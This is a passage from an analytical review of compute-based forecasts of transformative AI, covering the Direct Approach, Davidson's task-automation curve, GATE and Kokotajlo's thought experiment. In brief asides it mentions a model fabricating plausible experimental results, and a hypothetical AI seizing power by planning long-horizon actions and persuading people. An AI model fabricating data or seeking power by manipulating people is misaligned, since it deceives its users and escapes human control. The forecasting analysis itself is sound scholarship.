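But the ideal judge in the formula knows how people write but not what a particular experiment would find, and can't repeat the experiment to catch fraud. If a model filled a results table with invented measurements that had the right frequencies, the judge would have no evidence against it. More training on text wouldn't help the model get the results right, because experimental outcomes that nobody could predict from earlier text are part of the irreducible loss in the scaling law.

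Barnett largely accepted this. He agreed that science requires looking at the world and said he was mainly trying to predict when language models could reason reliably over long stretches of text. He called his assumption that TAI would follow once such models existed questionable. Another commenter argued that important new papers go beyond anything in the training data, so the method might only measure how well a model rehashes what people already know. Barnett thought this was a good point too, but replied that models could already write original poetry, which suggests they learn how to produce such text rather than merely copy it. On this reading, 10^35 FLOP is an estimate of the computation needed to train a model that can think through a long problem in writing, but not necessarily do the rest of a scientist's job.

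The formula can also fail for ordinary writing. Sempere describes a model whose output is nearly always convincing but occasionally contains an obvious giveaway, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. Training loss is a poor measure of such mistakes because it is calculated on text that people wrote, which doesn't contain them. Suppose a model matched human writing perfectly except that about once every 230 tokens it produced something no person would write. Its divergence would be about 0.0044 nats per token, low enough for the default case, yet a human reader would detect the model within a page or so, far short of 21,000 tokens. Not all of a real model's errors are like this, but the more of them are, the less a low loss implies that the model can pass for human.

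A related weakness is the assumption that language is stationary and ergodic, meaning that its statistics don't change over time and a long enough sample is representative of the whole. Barnett and Besiroglu need this assumption because each token depends on the ones before it, so they can't add up the evidence as if each token were independent. They acknowledge that real language doesn't meet it, since a word can depend on something arbitrarily far back, but they think the approximation is useful. Sempere finds it reasonable on the whole but wonders whether it holds for texts that contain new discoveries. Text also depends on events that the model never sees, and a commenter suggested that ignoring this probably makes the estimate of required computation too low.

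### How far the scaling law can stretch

The default case depends on knowing the entropy of human text very precisely. Its target of 0.0044 nats is about 0.26% of the fitted irreducible loss, 1.69. If the lowest loss that models of this kind could reach were 0.3% above the true entropy, no amount of compute would meet the target.

Barnett's defence is that with a broad enough range of possible models, the irreducible loss should equal the entropy of language. He concedes that real models probably wouldn't reach that entropy, partly because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Independent estimates of the entropy don't settle whether the two are equal. Liu converts Hoffmann and colleagues' figure to 0.54 bits per character, while most of the other estimates, many of them upper bounds, are around 0.8. A later refit by Epoch AI, which Convergence Analysis summarises, put the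 irreducible loss at 1.82 nats per token, a change of about thirty times the target.

In addition, the Hoffmann fit describes internet text, but the threshold is about scientific papers. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) confirms that such scaling laws apply only to the type of text the model trained on. It also finds regular relationships between a model's losses on different datasets, so researchers may be able to convert a law for one kind of text to another. Epoch AI says its default inputs take the mismatch into account, but doesn't explain how. Barnett said he would have preferred data on scientific text but had none.

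Papers alone couldn't supply enough training data at this scale. Epoch AI takes its figure for the length of a typical paper from an analysis of 120 million papers, which together would contain about 7 × 10^11 tokens, or one seven-millionth of what the default case requires. Nearly all of the training data would have to be something else, so a model's average loss could keep falling because it was getting better at predicting other kinds of text, with little improvement in science.

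Predicting ability from loss may itself introduce error. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that forecasting language models' benchmark scores directly from the training budget extrapolated better than the usual two-stage method of predicting loss first, which is prone to compounding errors. The Direct Approach also has two stages, and it can't easily skip the first, because there is no record of how long models of different sizes have fooled expert readers of scientific papers. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested testing the method on noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where researchers could compare its ceilings with the compute actually used to train good players.

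### From a ceiling to a central estimate

If the premise holds, 10^35 FLOP is enough. It may be far more than necessary, because a model can be competent without imitating people, and AI could transform the economy through work other than science. Epoch AI therefore calls the figure a soft upper bound, meaning that for any given set of inputs, it is reasonably confident the true requirement is no higher.

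Reinforcement learning after pretraining widens the gap between the upper bound and the true requirement. Developers can reward a model when its program runs or its proof is correct, whether or not a person would have written it that way. The model's k-performance can therefore fall as it gets better at the work, because its writing may become easier to recognise. The upper bound still holds, since developers could train by imitation alone, but it may be far above the compute they need. Liu similarly concluded from the cost that the first AI scientist would not be a scaled-up GPT. Using a slowdown of 10 and a 4,000-word paper, Liu estimated that a model able to pass would take about two billion times as much compute as GPT-4, at a price of some 200 years of world output.

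Epoch AI makes two adjustments to turn the ceiling into a forecast. The first accounts for the fact that no training run so far has produced TAI. Epoch AI treats the arrival of TAI as a chance event that becomes more likely each year as training runs grow. Eight years of runs around 10^17 FLOP, two years around 10^23 and one year around 10^25 without TAI then lower the probability of requirements somewhat above 10^25 FLOP as well as those below it. Deleting only the probability below 10^25 FLOP would leave a sudden jump at that point, as if a run slightly larger than the biggest to date might well succeed. Epoch AI says it knows of no principled way to make this adjustment, and how much to smooth the jump is a choice.

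The second adjustment is the five-sevenths rule, which Epoch AI added in July 2023. It multiplies each value's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in OOMs, by five-sevenths, so 10^35 becomes about 10^32. Epoch AI argues that the ceiling is unlikely to be more than a few OOMs above the true requirement, provided that models trained to predict text remain the dominant approach. That supports a reduction of about three OOMs, but not this particular rule. The rule lowers 10^28 by less than one OOM and 10^40 by more than four, and Epoch AI doesn't explain why imitation should be more wasteful when the requirement is larger. The rule also narrows the distribution, reducing a standard deviation of seven OOMs to five, without any new evidence about how slow human judges are.

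Barnett's later estimate, about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, agrees with the adjusted figure but isn't independent of it. He described it as the original distribution lowered by a few orders of magnitude, because that distribution is an upper bound. He also checked it against recent progress. He thought the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was worth about three orders of magnitude of effective compute, so 10^32 would be about 2.3 such steps beyond GPT-4, which fitted his intuition. A critic who considered imitation a very inefficient way to train powerful AI preferred about four orders of magnitude above GPT-4, or roughly 10^29 FLOP. The choice between these figures depends on how inefficient imitation is, which the Direct Approach cannot measure.

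When Barnett introduced the method, he said it would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting TAI, though he thought it was probably still better than Cotra's. He and Besiroglu still make some use of biological comparisons. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote, models how AI automation would affect the economy and uses the human brain as a guide to the computation needed to run AI on the hardest tasks.

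## Reading a task-automation estimate

Cotra's method and the Direct Approach each estimate a single threshold. Davidson gives each share of the economy's cognitive tasks its own requirement, because he expects AI to learn some kinds of work long before others. With 2020 algorithms, he estimates 10^36 FLOP for all the tasks and 10^32 FLOP for a fifth of them. The ratio between these figures, four orders of magnitude, is the effective FLOP gap.

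He built the framework to study how quickly AI would cross that gap. The requirements are therefore inputs he chose before running the model, so its detailed simulations of investment and research add no evidence for them.

### What counts as a share of tasks

The full *Takeoff speeds report* fixes each task's weight at its 2020 earnings because tasks tend to lose economic importance once machines do them, as growing food has. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to workers, so 1% of the tasks was worth roughly $500 billion a year and 20% roughly $10 trillion. Estimates of AI revenue at the time ran from $10 billion to $100 billion, so Davidson concluded that AI could do less than 1% of the tasks.

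AI also has to be able to do a task "readily", meaning that organisations could make the necessary changes to their software and workflows within a year, and that doing so would be profitable. If companies had to spend a decade reorganising before a system could do a fifth of all work, that system would not meet the 20% mark.

Davidson admits that the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could account for it, and that 50% was too close to being transformative.

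### From two figures to a curve

A user of the model enters only the requirement for all tasks and the size of the gap. A formula then calculates the requirement for each smaller share of tasks. It divides the gap, measured in OOMs, into seven equal steps and places each share a fixed number of steps below the requirement for all tasks. The requirement for a fifth of the tasks is seven steps below, and the requirement for half is four steps below.

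With a gap of four OOMs, each step is 4/7 of an OOM. For half of the tasks, the exponent is therefore

36 − 4 × (4/7) ≈ 33.7

The estimate for half the tasks is about 5 × 10^33 FLOP, roughly 200 times less than for all of them. For shares not listed in the formula, the model interpolates linearly between the nearest two on the logarithmic scale. Three quarters is midway between half and all, so its exponent is (33.7 + 36)/2 = 34.85, which gives about 7 × 10^34 FLOP.

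| Share of tasks | Steps below the top | All tasks at 10^36, gap of 4 OOMs | All tasks at 10^39, gap of 7 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 75% | 2 | 7 × 10^34 | 10^37 |
| 50% | 4 | 5 × 10^33 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 7 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^30 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 4 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^29 |
| The first tasks | 10.5 | 10^30 | 3 × 10^28 |

The third column uses Davidson's best guesses. The last column is a harder case that critics have used to test the formula.

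On the best-guess curve, going from 10^31 to 10^32 FLOP adds about 11 percentage points to the share of tasks unlocked, and going from 10^35 to 10^36 adds about 22. The *Takeoff speeds report* defends this general shape by arguing that each recent order of magnitude of training compute had unlocked very few tasks, so later ones would have to unlock more. But it calls the method of filling in the curve "pretty hacky".

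The bottom of the curve is the least reliable part. The formula makes the distance from the first tasks to 20% half as wide as the distance from 20% to 100%, but Davidson's own guess is that the two are about equal or that the lower one is wider. He didn't use that guess because it would rule out too many scenarios. Suppose automating all tasks requires 10^30 FLOP and the distance from 20% to 100% is four orders of magnitude. If the lower distance were equal, automating the first 1% of tasks would require only about 10^22 FLOP. PaLM's training run was already hundreds of times larger than that, so AI should have been able to add well over $500 billion a year to the economy, but there was no sign of this in AI revenues.

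### Where 10^36 comes from

In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says he took Cotra's median of 10^35 FLOP for transformative AI and added one order of magnitude, because AI that can do every cognitive task should be harder to develop. The footnote gives no calculation for the size of that adjustment.

For his main set of 10,000 simulations, Davidson shifted Cotra's whole distribution up by one order of magnitude. He also lowered the probability that training would require more computation than evolution used, from 10% to 4%.

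Davidson derived his estimate of 10^36 from Cotra's 10^35, which is why the two are close. His figure is therefore not independent evidence about how much compute TAI requires, and any error in her estimate carries over. If her tenfold adjustment from brain to model is wrong, so is every figure in the third column of the table. A reviewer of Davidson's draft, whose comments appear in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, distrusted this part of the framework and would not have been surprised if an artificial network could match the brain with 1% as many connections as the cortex has synapses.

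The framework works just as well with other starting points. Davidson repeated the simulations with a median of about 10^31 FLOP, and Kokotajlo has suggested settings of 3 × 10^29 FLOP and a gap of two orders of magnitude. Davidson adds the idea of a gap, and the evidence about its size, to the comparison.

### The case for a narrow gap

Davidson illustrates the effective FLOP gap with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human abilities form a landscape and AI is a rising flood. Tasks that are easy for AI, such as arithmetic, are in the valleys, and hard ones are on the peaks. The gap is how far the water has to rise to go from covering a fifth of the land to covering all of it.

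Some of the evidence for a narrow gap comes from brains. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates from studies of brain volume and IQ that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size equals about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add roughly 110 points. Davidson's intuition is that raising a worker's IQ from 45 to 155 would raise the share of cognitive tasks they can do from less than a fifth to nearly all. If a model ten times larger also needs ten times as much data, its training takes 100 times as much compute, so the gap is two OOMs.

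The gap could be smaller still. People with larger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from, so perhaps the data needn't grow, which would make the gap one OOM. Using an IQ range of 70 to 125 also halves the gap in OOMs, and both changes together reduce it to half an OOM. A comparison with chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours, gives one to two OOMs.

This reasoning treats intelligence as a single scale, but AI's abilities are much more uneven than a person's. For example, a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally. Davidson accepts that this unevenness makes the gap wider than the brain comparisons imply.

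His other main argument is that automating part of a job is difficult. Suppose the economy consists of 100 basic tasks, every larger piece of work uses 90 of them, and companies find AI practical for a piece of work only when it can do at least 80 of those 90. If AI learns the basic tasks one at a time in random order, very little changes until it has learned most of them, and then nearly all the work becomes possible to automate at about the same time. The one-year limit in the definition of "readily" strengthens this argument because it leaves companies little time to rearrange work around a partly capable system.

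### The case for a wide gap

The strongest evidence for a wide gap is that some kinds of task need far more training computation than others. The researcher Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of GPT models on a set of language benchmarks. He found that passing 90% on the last benchmark would take about four to five orders of magnitude more training computation than passing 90% on the first. The *Takeoff speeds report* reduces this to about three orders of magnitude to allow for more efficient scaling. It then adds two because people had chosen those benchmarks to challenge the same generation of models, while the economy's tasks vary much more.

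Training methods also differ in the computation they need. AlphaStar had 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, had 117 million parameters and took about 10^19 FLOP. If text prediction is enough for some jobs but others require training like AlphaStar's, the training method alone could make their compute requirements differ by four orders of magnitude.

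Horizon length could have a similar effect. If a horizon of ten seconds were enough for AI to learn a fifth of the tasks, but the hardest tasks needed a horizon of a month, the gap would be more than five OOMs, assuming the models were the same size. Davidson gives this argument little weight because he isn't sure that horizon length is a useful concept, but he gives it more weight if the requirement for all tasks is very high.

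He also considers how much models improve with scale. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2. He guesses that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need about two more increases of that size to do all of them. That comes to five orders of magnitude, or about four with more efficient scaling.

Taking all this together, Davidson settles on four OOMs and says he wouldn't be surprised by one or eight. His best guess falls to two to three OOMs if automating all tasks requires 10^30 FLOP, and rises to five to six if it requires 10^38 or more. The median gap in the simulations is only 3.3 OOMs, because he rejects combinations of settings that imply AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give a median of three to four.

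*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that this procedure probably makes the gap too narrow. Evidence from a single domain, such as the training needed to go from amateur Go player to the world's best, has little to do with the distance between the easiest and hardest work in the economy. AI passed the whole human range in some domains before it entered that range in others. The reviewer also objected to averaging lower bounds. If brain size shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and differences between domains show that it is at least five, we should conclude that it is at least five. The differences can also add up, since the hardest task that requires reinforcement learning might be eight orders of magnitude above the easiest language task.

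The objection is persuasive for the brain evidence, but how a wider gap would change the requirements is less clear. If all tasks still require 10^36 FLOP, a gap of eight OOMs lowers the requirement for a fifth of them to 10^28 and for half of them to about 3 × 10^31. But a wider gap might instead raise the requirement for the hardest tasks. In his case for a slow transition, Davidson suggests using the gap to set a minimum for the requirement for all tasks. If a fifth of tasks require 10^30 FLOP and the gap is eight OOMs, then all tasks require 10^38.

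### When harder final tasks make early ones easier

A critic who examined the model's code found that the formula can give odd results. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need far more reinforcement learning than expected, and raises the requirement for automating all tasks from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP. The forecaster's view of the easier tasks hasn't changed, so the requirement for automating 20% of tasks stays at 10^32 FLOP, and the gap grows from four to seven orders of magnitude.

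In the last column of the table, the requirement for 10% of the tasks falls by a factor of more than four, and the requirement for 5% by a factor of about twelve. They fall because widening the gap makes each of the seven steps larger, and the formula places the easiest tasks a fixed number of steps below the top. In the full model, investment accelerates once AI can do 6% of the tasks, so this more pessimistic assumption about the hardest tasks brings the acceleration forward by about two and a half years.

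Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably bunched together below it too, other things being equal. That is reasonable for someone who knows only that tasks vary a lot in difficulty, but it doesn't help a forecaster whose new evidence concerns only the hardest tasks.

The critic's alternative ties the easiest tasks to the 20% figure, so that automating 10% of the tasks always requires about 14% as much compute as automating 20%, and automating 5% requires about 4% as much. This fixes the problem at the bottom of the curve but creates another in the middle, because the requirement for half of the tasks is a weighted average of the figures for 20% and 100%, and the 100% figure dominates. In the example, the requirement for half rises a thousandfold, to about 5 × 10^36 FLOP, while Davidson's formula raises it only about twentyfold. Neither formula lets a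 forecaster make just the last few tasks harder. A forecaster with a definite view about a particular share would do better to enter its requirement directly.

Two other problems concern the list of tasks. Automating one task can standardise the work around it and make the next task easier to automate, so the requirements may fall as AI spreads. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges this but describes the effect as small compared with the other uncertainties. The economy also creates new tasks, and AI that can do everything people did in 2020 may not be able to do them. Davidson suggests including new tasks in the requirement for 100% automation. The critic objected that the requirement then depends on when such AI arrives, which is one of the things the model is supposed to predict.

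### What GATE changed

GATE, Erdil and colleagues' 2025 economic model, also links effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can do. The requirement for full automation is again an input that users can change. GATE sets the gap with a "FLOP gap fraction" of 0.52 rather than a number of OOMs, so its setting can't be compared directly with Davidson's four OOMs.

The biggest change is to what the requirement measures. A trained model can often do better if it has more computation when it runs, for example to reason for longer or to try many solutions and choose the best. Davidson treated this as an extension to his main estimate and thought it could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, possibly more. GATE includes it in the basic equation:

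capability = training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

Capability is measured in effective FLOP, and the inference multiplier is how many times more computation the model can use when it runs. Replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes m orders of magnitude of extra running compute, where m is between 1 and 2. In the paper's example, a training run of 10^30 FLOP with a multiplier of 100 and an m of 2 gives a capability of 10^31 effective FLOP.

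If a user entered Davidson's 10^36 as the requirement for full automation, a training run of 10^35 FLOP could therefore meet it on those settings. However, Erdil and colleagues cite evidence that single techniques can replace only one or two orders of magnitude of training computation, and that combinations rarely replace more than a few. The AI also needs the extra runtime computation every time it does the task, so some tasks may be technically possible to automate but too expensive.

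GATE also replaces the single large training run with a running total of developers' training compute. This makes little difference while the compute used each year grows quickly. If it quadruples every year, all earlier years together add only a third to the latest year's compute.

Davidson and GATE also define full automation differently. Davidson counts only cognitive tasks, while GATE covers labour in general and doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive work. Erdil and colleagues list the lack of this distinction among the model's limitations, along with its fixed set of tasks. An optional setting lets investors be uncertain about how much compute automation requires and learn from what happens, but the user still has to supply the possible requirements.

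### Comparing the right share of tasks

The most common mistake with Davidson's framework is to compare his 10^36 FLOP with another method's figure for the first transformative system. This makes him look more pessimistic than Cotra by a factor of ten, although the whole difference comes from his stricter target. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay explaining his work, makes the opposite mistake by using Cotra's 10^35 FLOP as the figure for AI that can do 100% of jobs.

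One way to correct for the target is to remove the order of magnitude that Davidson added, but this returns Cotra's 10^35 FLOP and adds no new information. The other way is to decide what share of tasks AI would have to automate to be transformative, then read the requirement for that share off the curve. For half of the tasks, which Davidson thought might be nearly enough, the requirement is about 5 × 10^33 FLOP.

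These two corrections differ by a factor of about twenty. On the best-guess curve, 10^35 FLOP is enough for about 78% of the tasks, so adding one OOM to Cotra's figure assumes that AI becomes transformative when it can do 78% of them. A forecaster who accepts her 10^35 but thinks half of the tasks would be enough should add about 2.3 OOMs, putting the requirement for all tasks at about 2 × 10^37 FLOP.

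## Asking what 10^35 FLOP could build

The methods described so far start from a level of ability and estimate the compute needed to reach it. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo instead fixes the compute at 10^35 FLOP, roughly Cotra's median, and asks what people could build with it using the algorithms of 2020.

One reviewer of the post pointed out an advantage of starting with an amount of compute and asking what it could build. If we instead ask how much compute an imagined technology needs, we assume that building it is a sensible use of that compute, when there may be an easier way to get the same result.

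In Kokotajlo's story, computers suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. AI research continues for five years much as it really did, but at a far larger scale. DeepMind and OpenAI use about 10^35 FLOP, compared with about 10^23 for the real AlphaStar and GPT-3, and ordinary academic projects use about 10^32 instead of 10^20. Kokotajlo asks how likely it is that TAI would appear by the end of 2020.

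He doesn't expect anyone to have that much compute soon. In *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Collman, Perret and a co-author (2021) initially thought his argument depended on someone getting that much, and objected that he hadn't shown how. He replied that he was only testing Cotra's distribution, which puts about half of its probability above 10^35 FLOP.

### Five ways to spend the budget

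**OmegaStar** is a version of AlphaStar about ten million times larger, which makes it roughly the size of a human brain. (AlphaStar had about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses.) Kokotajlo would train it on all 30,000 or so games in the Steam online store, with as much practice on each as AlphaStar had on StarCraft. If the cost of each step of play grows in proportion to the model's size, training takes

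10^23 × 10^7 × 30,000 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP

He rounds this to 10^34 and calls it a tenth of the budget, though it is closer to a third. The rest would go to predicting text, images and video, and to talking to people online. But by Cotra's data rule, a model ten million times larger needs about 400,000 times as much data, and training on all of it would take about 4 × 10^35 FLOP, four times the budget.

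**Amp(GPT-7)** starts with a language model that has 10^17 parameters and trains on 10^17 pieces of text, audio and video. Users write a library of functions, such as splitting a vague question into precise ones or checking a claim against a web search. Developers then combine many calls to the model into what Kokotajlo calls a bureaucracy, in which some calls break a task into parts, others do the parts, and others assemble the results. Finally, they evolve the bureaucracies by running 50,000 of them for 100 million calls each, copying and varying the best ones, and repeating this for 50,000 generations.

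The 6ND rule gives the cost of training the model:

6 × 10^17 × 10^17 = 6 × 10^34 FLOP

Running a model takes only about two FLOP per parameter per token, so if each call processes a single token, the evolution costs

2 × 10^17 × 10^8 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 5 × 10^34 FLOP

The total is just over 10^35 FLOP, but it assumes one token per call, which a commenter noted is unrealistically low. With 1,000 tokens per call, the evolution alone would take 5 × 10^37 FLOP. To stay within the budget, the developers would have to reduce the evolution to about 1,400 bureaucracies and 1,400 generations.

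**Crystal Nights**, named after a short story, is for people who suspect that neural networks lack something essential. Researchers would fill a planet-sized virtual world with simple creatures and let intelligence evolve. Cotra estimates that evolution took 10^41 FLOP, so the simulation would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo thinks starting with large-brained land animals might save one or two orders of magnitude. The researchers could also make big brains need less energy, raise the mutation rate, prevent wasteful arms races such as the one over antler size, and reward creatures with food for solving puzzles. These measures would have to save the other four or five orders of magnitude, but Kokotajlo doesn't estimate how much they would save.

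He later asked how many chimpanzees a breeding programme would need to produce a species as intelligent as ours, and suggested that Crystal Nights would work if the answer was less than a trillion. If a chimpanzee's brain performs a third as many FLOP/s as a human's, 10^35 FLOP could simulate a trillion chimpanzee brains for about ten years each. Joseph Carlsmith, whose review Cotra used for the brain's computing power, objected that starting with something as clever as a chimpanzee assumes away much of the difficulty.

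**Skunkworks** uses the compute for engineering. It is based on antennas that NASA researchers designed by evolutionary search, generating designs, simulating them and varying the best. A pair of these antennas reached 93% efficiency on a mock-up of the spacecraft, while a pair designed by a contractor reached 38%. Kokotajlo imagines simulations that use a million times more compute, with 1,000 variations of each design over 1,000 generations, which together account for the factor of a trillion. He isn't sure this would be transformative, but thinks it might help people design tiny machines or weapons of mass destruction. A commenter from the aerospace industry said many of his own problems were limited by a lack of good experimental data, for example on how propellant sloshes in zero gravity, which more simulation wouldn't supply.

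In **Neuromorph**, researchers scan someone's brain, copy what they can into a simulation and fill in the rest with random but biologically plausible detail. Kokotajlo uses a detailed neuron model that takes 1.2 million FLOP per second for each neuron, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for a whole brain. A simulated year takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which he rounds up to 10^25. With 10^35 FLOP, researchers could try 100,000 variations for a year each and repeat this for 100,000 generations, keeping whatever works best. The aim is to find something intelligent, even if it has none of the original person's memories or personality.

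### How likely is it that one would work?

Kokotajlo answered 90%. He said his own reasoning pointed to 99%, but that he had lowered it to allow for other people's judgement and for problems he hadn't thought of.

Having five projects greatly raises the figure. If each had an independent 50% chance of success, there would be a 97% chance that at least one worked. But they could easily fail together, because OmegaStar and Amp both depend on large networks continuing to improve with size, and Amp, Crystal Nights and Neuromorph all depend on evolutionary search finding something good within a limited number of generations.

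The reviewer who liked the general approach found the projects much less convincing because they describe inputs rather than outcomes. Nobody knows what 50,000 generations of bureaucracies would achieve, or how much worse 1,600 generations would be. The reviewer also asked why nobody had run a smaller version of the same search, with 1,600 bureaucracies, 1,600 generations and 10,000 calls per run, which GPT-3's training budget would have covered.

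Kokotajlo accepted that he had left readers to judge for themselves what the systems could do. He said this was mainly for lack of space, but also because he was wary of publishing detailed designs for powerful AI. He had in mind an argument from existing trends. As systems were scaled up, their performance on many tests had improved steadily, and they had gained abilities such as learning a new task from a few examples.

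For GPT-7, which is one part of one project, performance can be estimated from training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, published a year after the post, implies that GPT-7's reducible loss would be about 0.008 nats per token, roughly a fortieth of GPT-3's. With the default slowdown factor of 53, its writing would pass for human for about 12,000 tokens, or two scientific papers, compared with about 300 for GPT-3. This gives some support to the claim that GPT-7 would be far more capable, but the estimate has all the weaknesses of the Direct Approach. Kokotajlo had expected the total loss to fall to a quarter of GPT-3's, which is impossible under this law because most of GPT-3's loss is irreducible. No similar law exists for the evolutionary stage or for Crystal Nights.

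Vivid descriptions may also make success seem more likely than it is. Kokotajlo asked readers to record their probabilities and was surprised that nearly all agreed with him, since he had expected many answers between 10% and 50%. But they had just read five enthusiastic descriptions of what the compute could do, so their agreement is weak evidence.

A useful check is to ask whether someone in an earlier decade could have told an equally exciting story and been wrong. Kokotajlo says that experts in 2010 would have expected a system like Amp to struggle even with grammatical English, because they had no scaling trends to extrapolate. He concedes that Neuromorph and Skunkworks do badly on this test, but says they contribute only a little to his total.

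Neuromorph could also be tested cheaply on the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. A commenter calculated that running 100 generations of 100 simulated worms for a day each would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or around $3, and asked why nobody had produced a convincing worm if the method works for people. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify what each neuron does, while humans have far too many neurons for that. The commenter replied that a worm a hundred times harder would still cost only $300. He expected the project to fail on details that nobody can foresee by reasoning alone, and thought that searching over all of them would quickly exhaust the budget. Kokotajlo said this lowered his confidence in Neuromorph. He had put it above 50%, though he already considered it the least promising of the five.

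The story also assumes unlimited progress in hardware but no extra data. Karnofsky (2021), in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees that compute is probably not the only obstacle. To train AI on a task, developers need to let it make a huge number of attempts and have some way to tell which ones succeeded, which may be prohibitively difficult for something like scientific research. Karnofsky still finds the idea of "swimming in compute" persuasive, but partly because he is thinking of 2060, which would leave 40 years to collect data and solve other problems. Kokotajlo's researchers have only five years. OmegaStar avoids some of the difficulty because games come with their own environments and scores, but it then has to transfer what it learns to work outside games.

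After talking to people who disagreed with him, Kokotajlo lowered his answer to 80% and listed the ways 10^35 FLOP could fall short.

- Scaling might level off. He gave this about a 20% chance within the next six orders of magnitude, and a 15% chance of ruling out the projects that depend on scaling. He put the chance that none of the others would work at 30%, so this accounts for a failure rate of only about 5%. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the scaling laws have mostly held so far, though training runs have covered only a few of the twelve orders of magnitude.
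- Long horizons might be necessary after all. In that case, 10^35 FLOP would be enough for impressive chatbots and medium-horizon tasks but not for anything transformative. He gave this 10%, because the rule would have to apply to every project, including Crystal Nights.
- Something unforeseen might go wrong, such as a missing ingredient that not even simulated evolution could find. He gave this 5% and included a shortage of data here, though he preferred to treat that as a delay of a couple of years and not as a reason to raise the requirement.

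Multiplying the chances of avoiding all three gives about 82%, close to his revised answer. Some people he talked to had reached a similar figure but cut it to 50%, reasoning that technology is usually harder than it looks. He disagreed because he thought people were even more biased against conclusions that sound strange.

Cotra's framework most directly challenges the 10% for long horizons. In the discussion under *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a commenter argued that AI capable of seizing power would have to plan over billions of steps, while a game takes thousands, and would have to process far more information at each step. Allowing for both would bring the requirement close to Cotra's. Kokotajlo replied that practice on thousands of different games would help a lot with learning to make longer plans, and that such a system could work by persuading people, without needing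 to control robots. Nobody had evidence near this scale to settle whether planning ability transfers that way.

### From a ceiling to a median

If we accept the 80% estimate, about 30 percentage points of the probability in Cotra's distribution must move from above 10^35 FLOP to below it. How far the median falls depends on where below 10^35 FLOP that probability goes.

Kokotajlo starts by rescaling the probability of every amount below 10^35 FLOP by the same factor. He compares this to estimating how much steel a bridge in his home town will need. Someone who knows little about bridges might think anything from 100 tons to a billion tons is possible. If they then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, they should rule out the largest figures and raise the probability of all the others, including 100 tons.

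A commenter used two coins to show how this can go wrong. You score one point if the first coin is heads. If the first is tails, you score two points if the second is heads and three if it is tails. The chances of one, two and three points are therefore 50%, 25% and 25%. If you then see that the second coin is heads, three points is impossible. Rescaling the two remaining chances to total 100% would raise the chance of one point to 67%, but it is still 50% because the coins are independent. The 25% from three points all goes to two points, which also becomes 50% likely.

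The same could be true of compute. Someone might think that 10^27 FLOP would be enough only if researchers found a surprisingly powerful combination of existing methods. Learning that brute force would work at 10^35 FLOP would barely change how likely they think such a discovery is, so they should put most of their probability on requirements not far below 10^35. Kokotajlo agreed that the effect of learning this depends on what else a person believes. But he thought the case for 10^35 applied almost as well to 10^34 or 10^33, so the probability should start to fall well before 10^35.

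He also argued, incorrectly, that anyone who gives 10^35 FLOP an 80% chance of being enough, but 10^29 only a 20% chance, must have an implausibly narrow distribution, with far more confidence in a requirement just below 10^35 than in one just above it. A bell curve with those two values has its median at 10^32 FLOP and a standard deviation of about 3.6 orders of magnitude, which is wider than Barnett's. It makes 10^34 only about 1.6 times as likely as 10^36.

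Even straightforward rescaling of Cotra's distribution doesn't produce Kokotajlo's own median. In 2023, he said that he had been assuming a median of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP when he wrote a story about the near future almost two years earlier. The table shows Cotra's median after rescaling, using the four-OOM approximation for each anchor.

| Probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough | Median after rescaling (FLOP) |
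|---|---|
| 49% (Cotra's distribution, unchanged) | 1.6 × 10^35 |
| 80% | 2 × 10^32 |
| 90% | 5 × 10^31 |
| 100% | 2 × 10^31 |

Even if it were certain that 10^35 FLOP would be enough, the median would still be more than fifty times higher than 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The thought experiment can therefore show that a distribution extends too high, but not where its median should be. Kokotajlo needs separate evidence about much smaller budgets to establish that.

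Daniel Kokotajlo thought he could have made much the same case in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* with six extra orders of magnitude, or 10^29 FLOP, though not with three. He chose twelve because that was Cotra's median, and partly to avoid publishing something close to a practical plan. He also cited extrapolations by Lukas Finnveden, which suggested that language models would match paid online workers on the tests most like next-word prediction at about 10^27 FLOP if progress continued at the same rate, or at about 10^30 on one such test if it slowed. Concluding that such a model would amount to TAI requires a further argument about what it could do, and none of Kokotajlo's five projects is designed for a budget that small.

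In response, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough for a similar level of AI, so he agreed that Cotra's distribution was too high. But he gave only a 25% chance that 10^29 FLOP would be enough. A bell curve fitted to those two figures on a logarithmic scale has a median of about 7 × 10^32 FLOP, about 2,000 times higher than Kokotajlo's.

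## Converting the estimates to one year's algorithms

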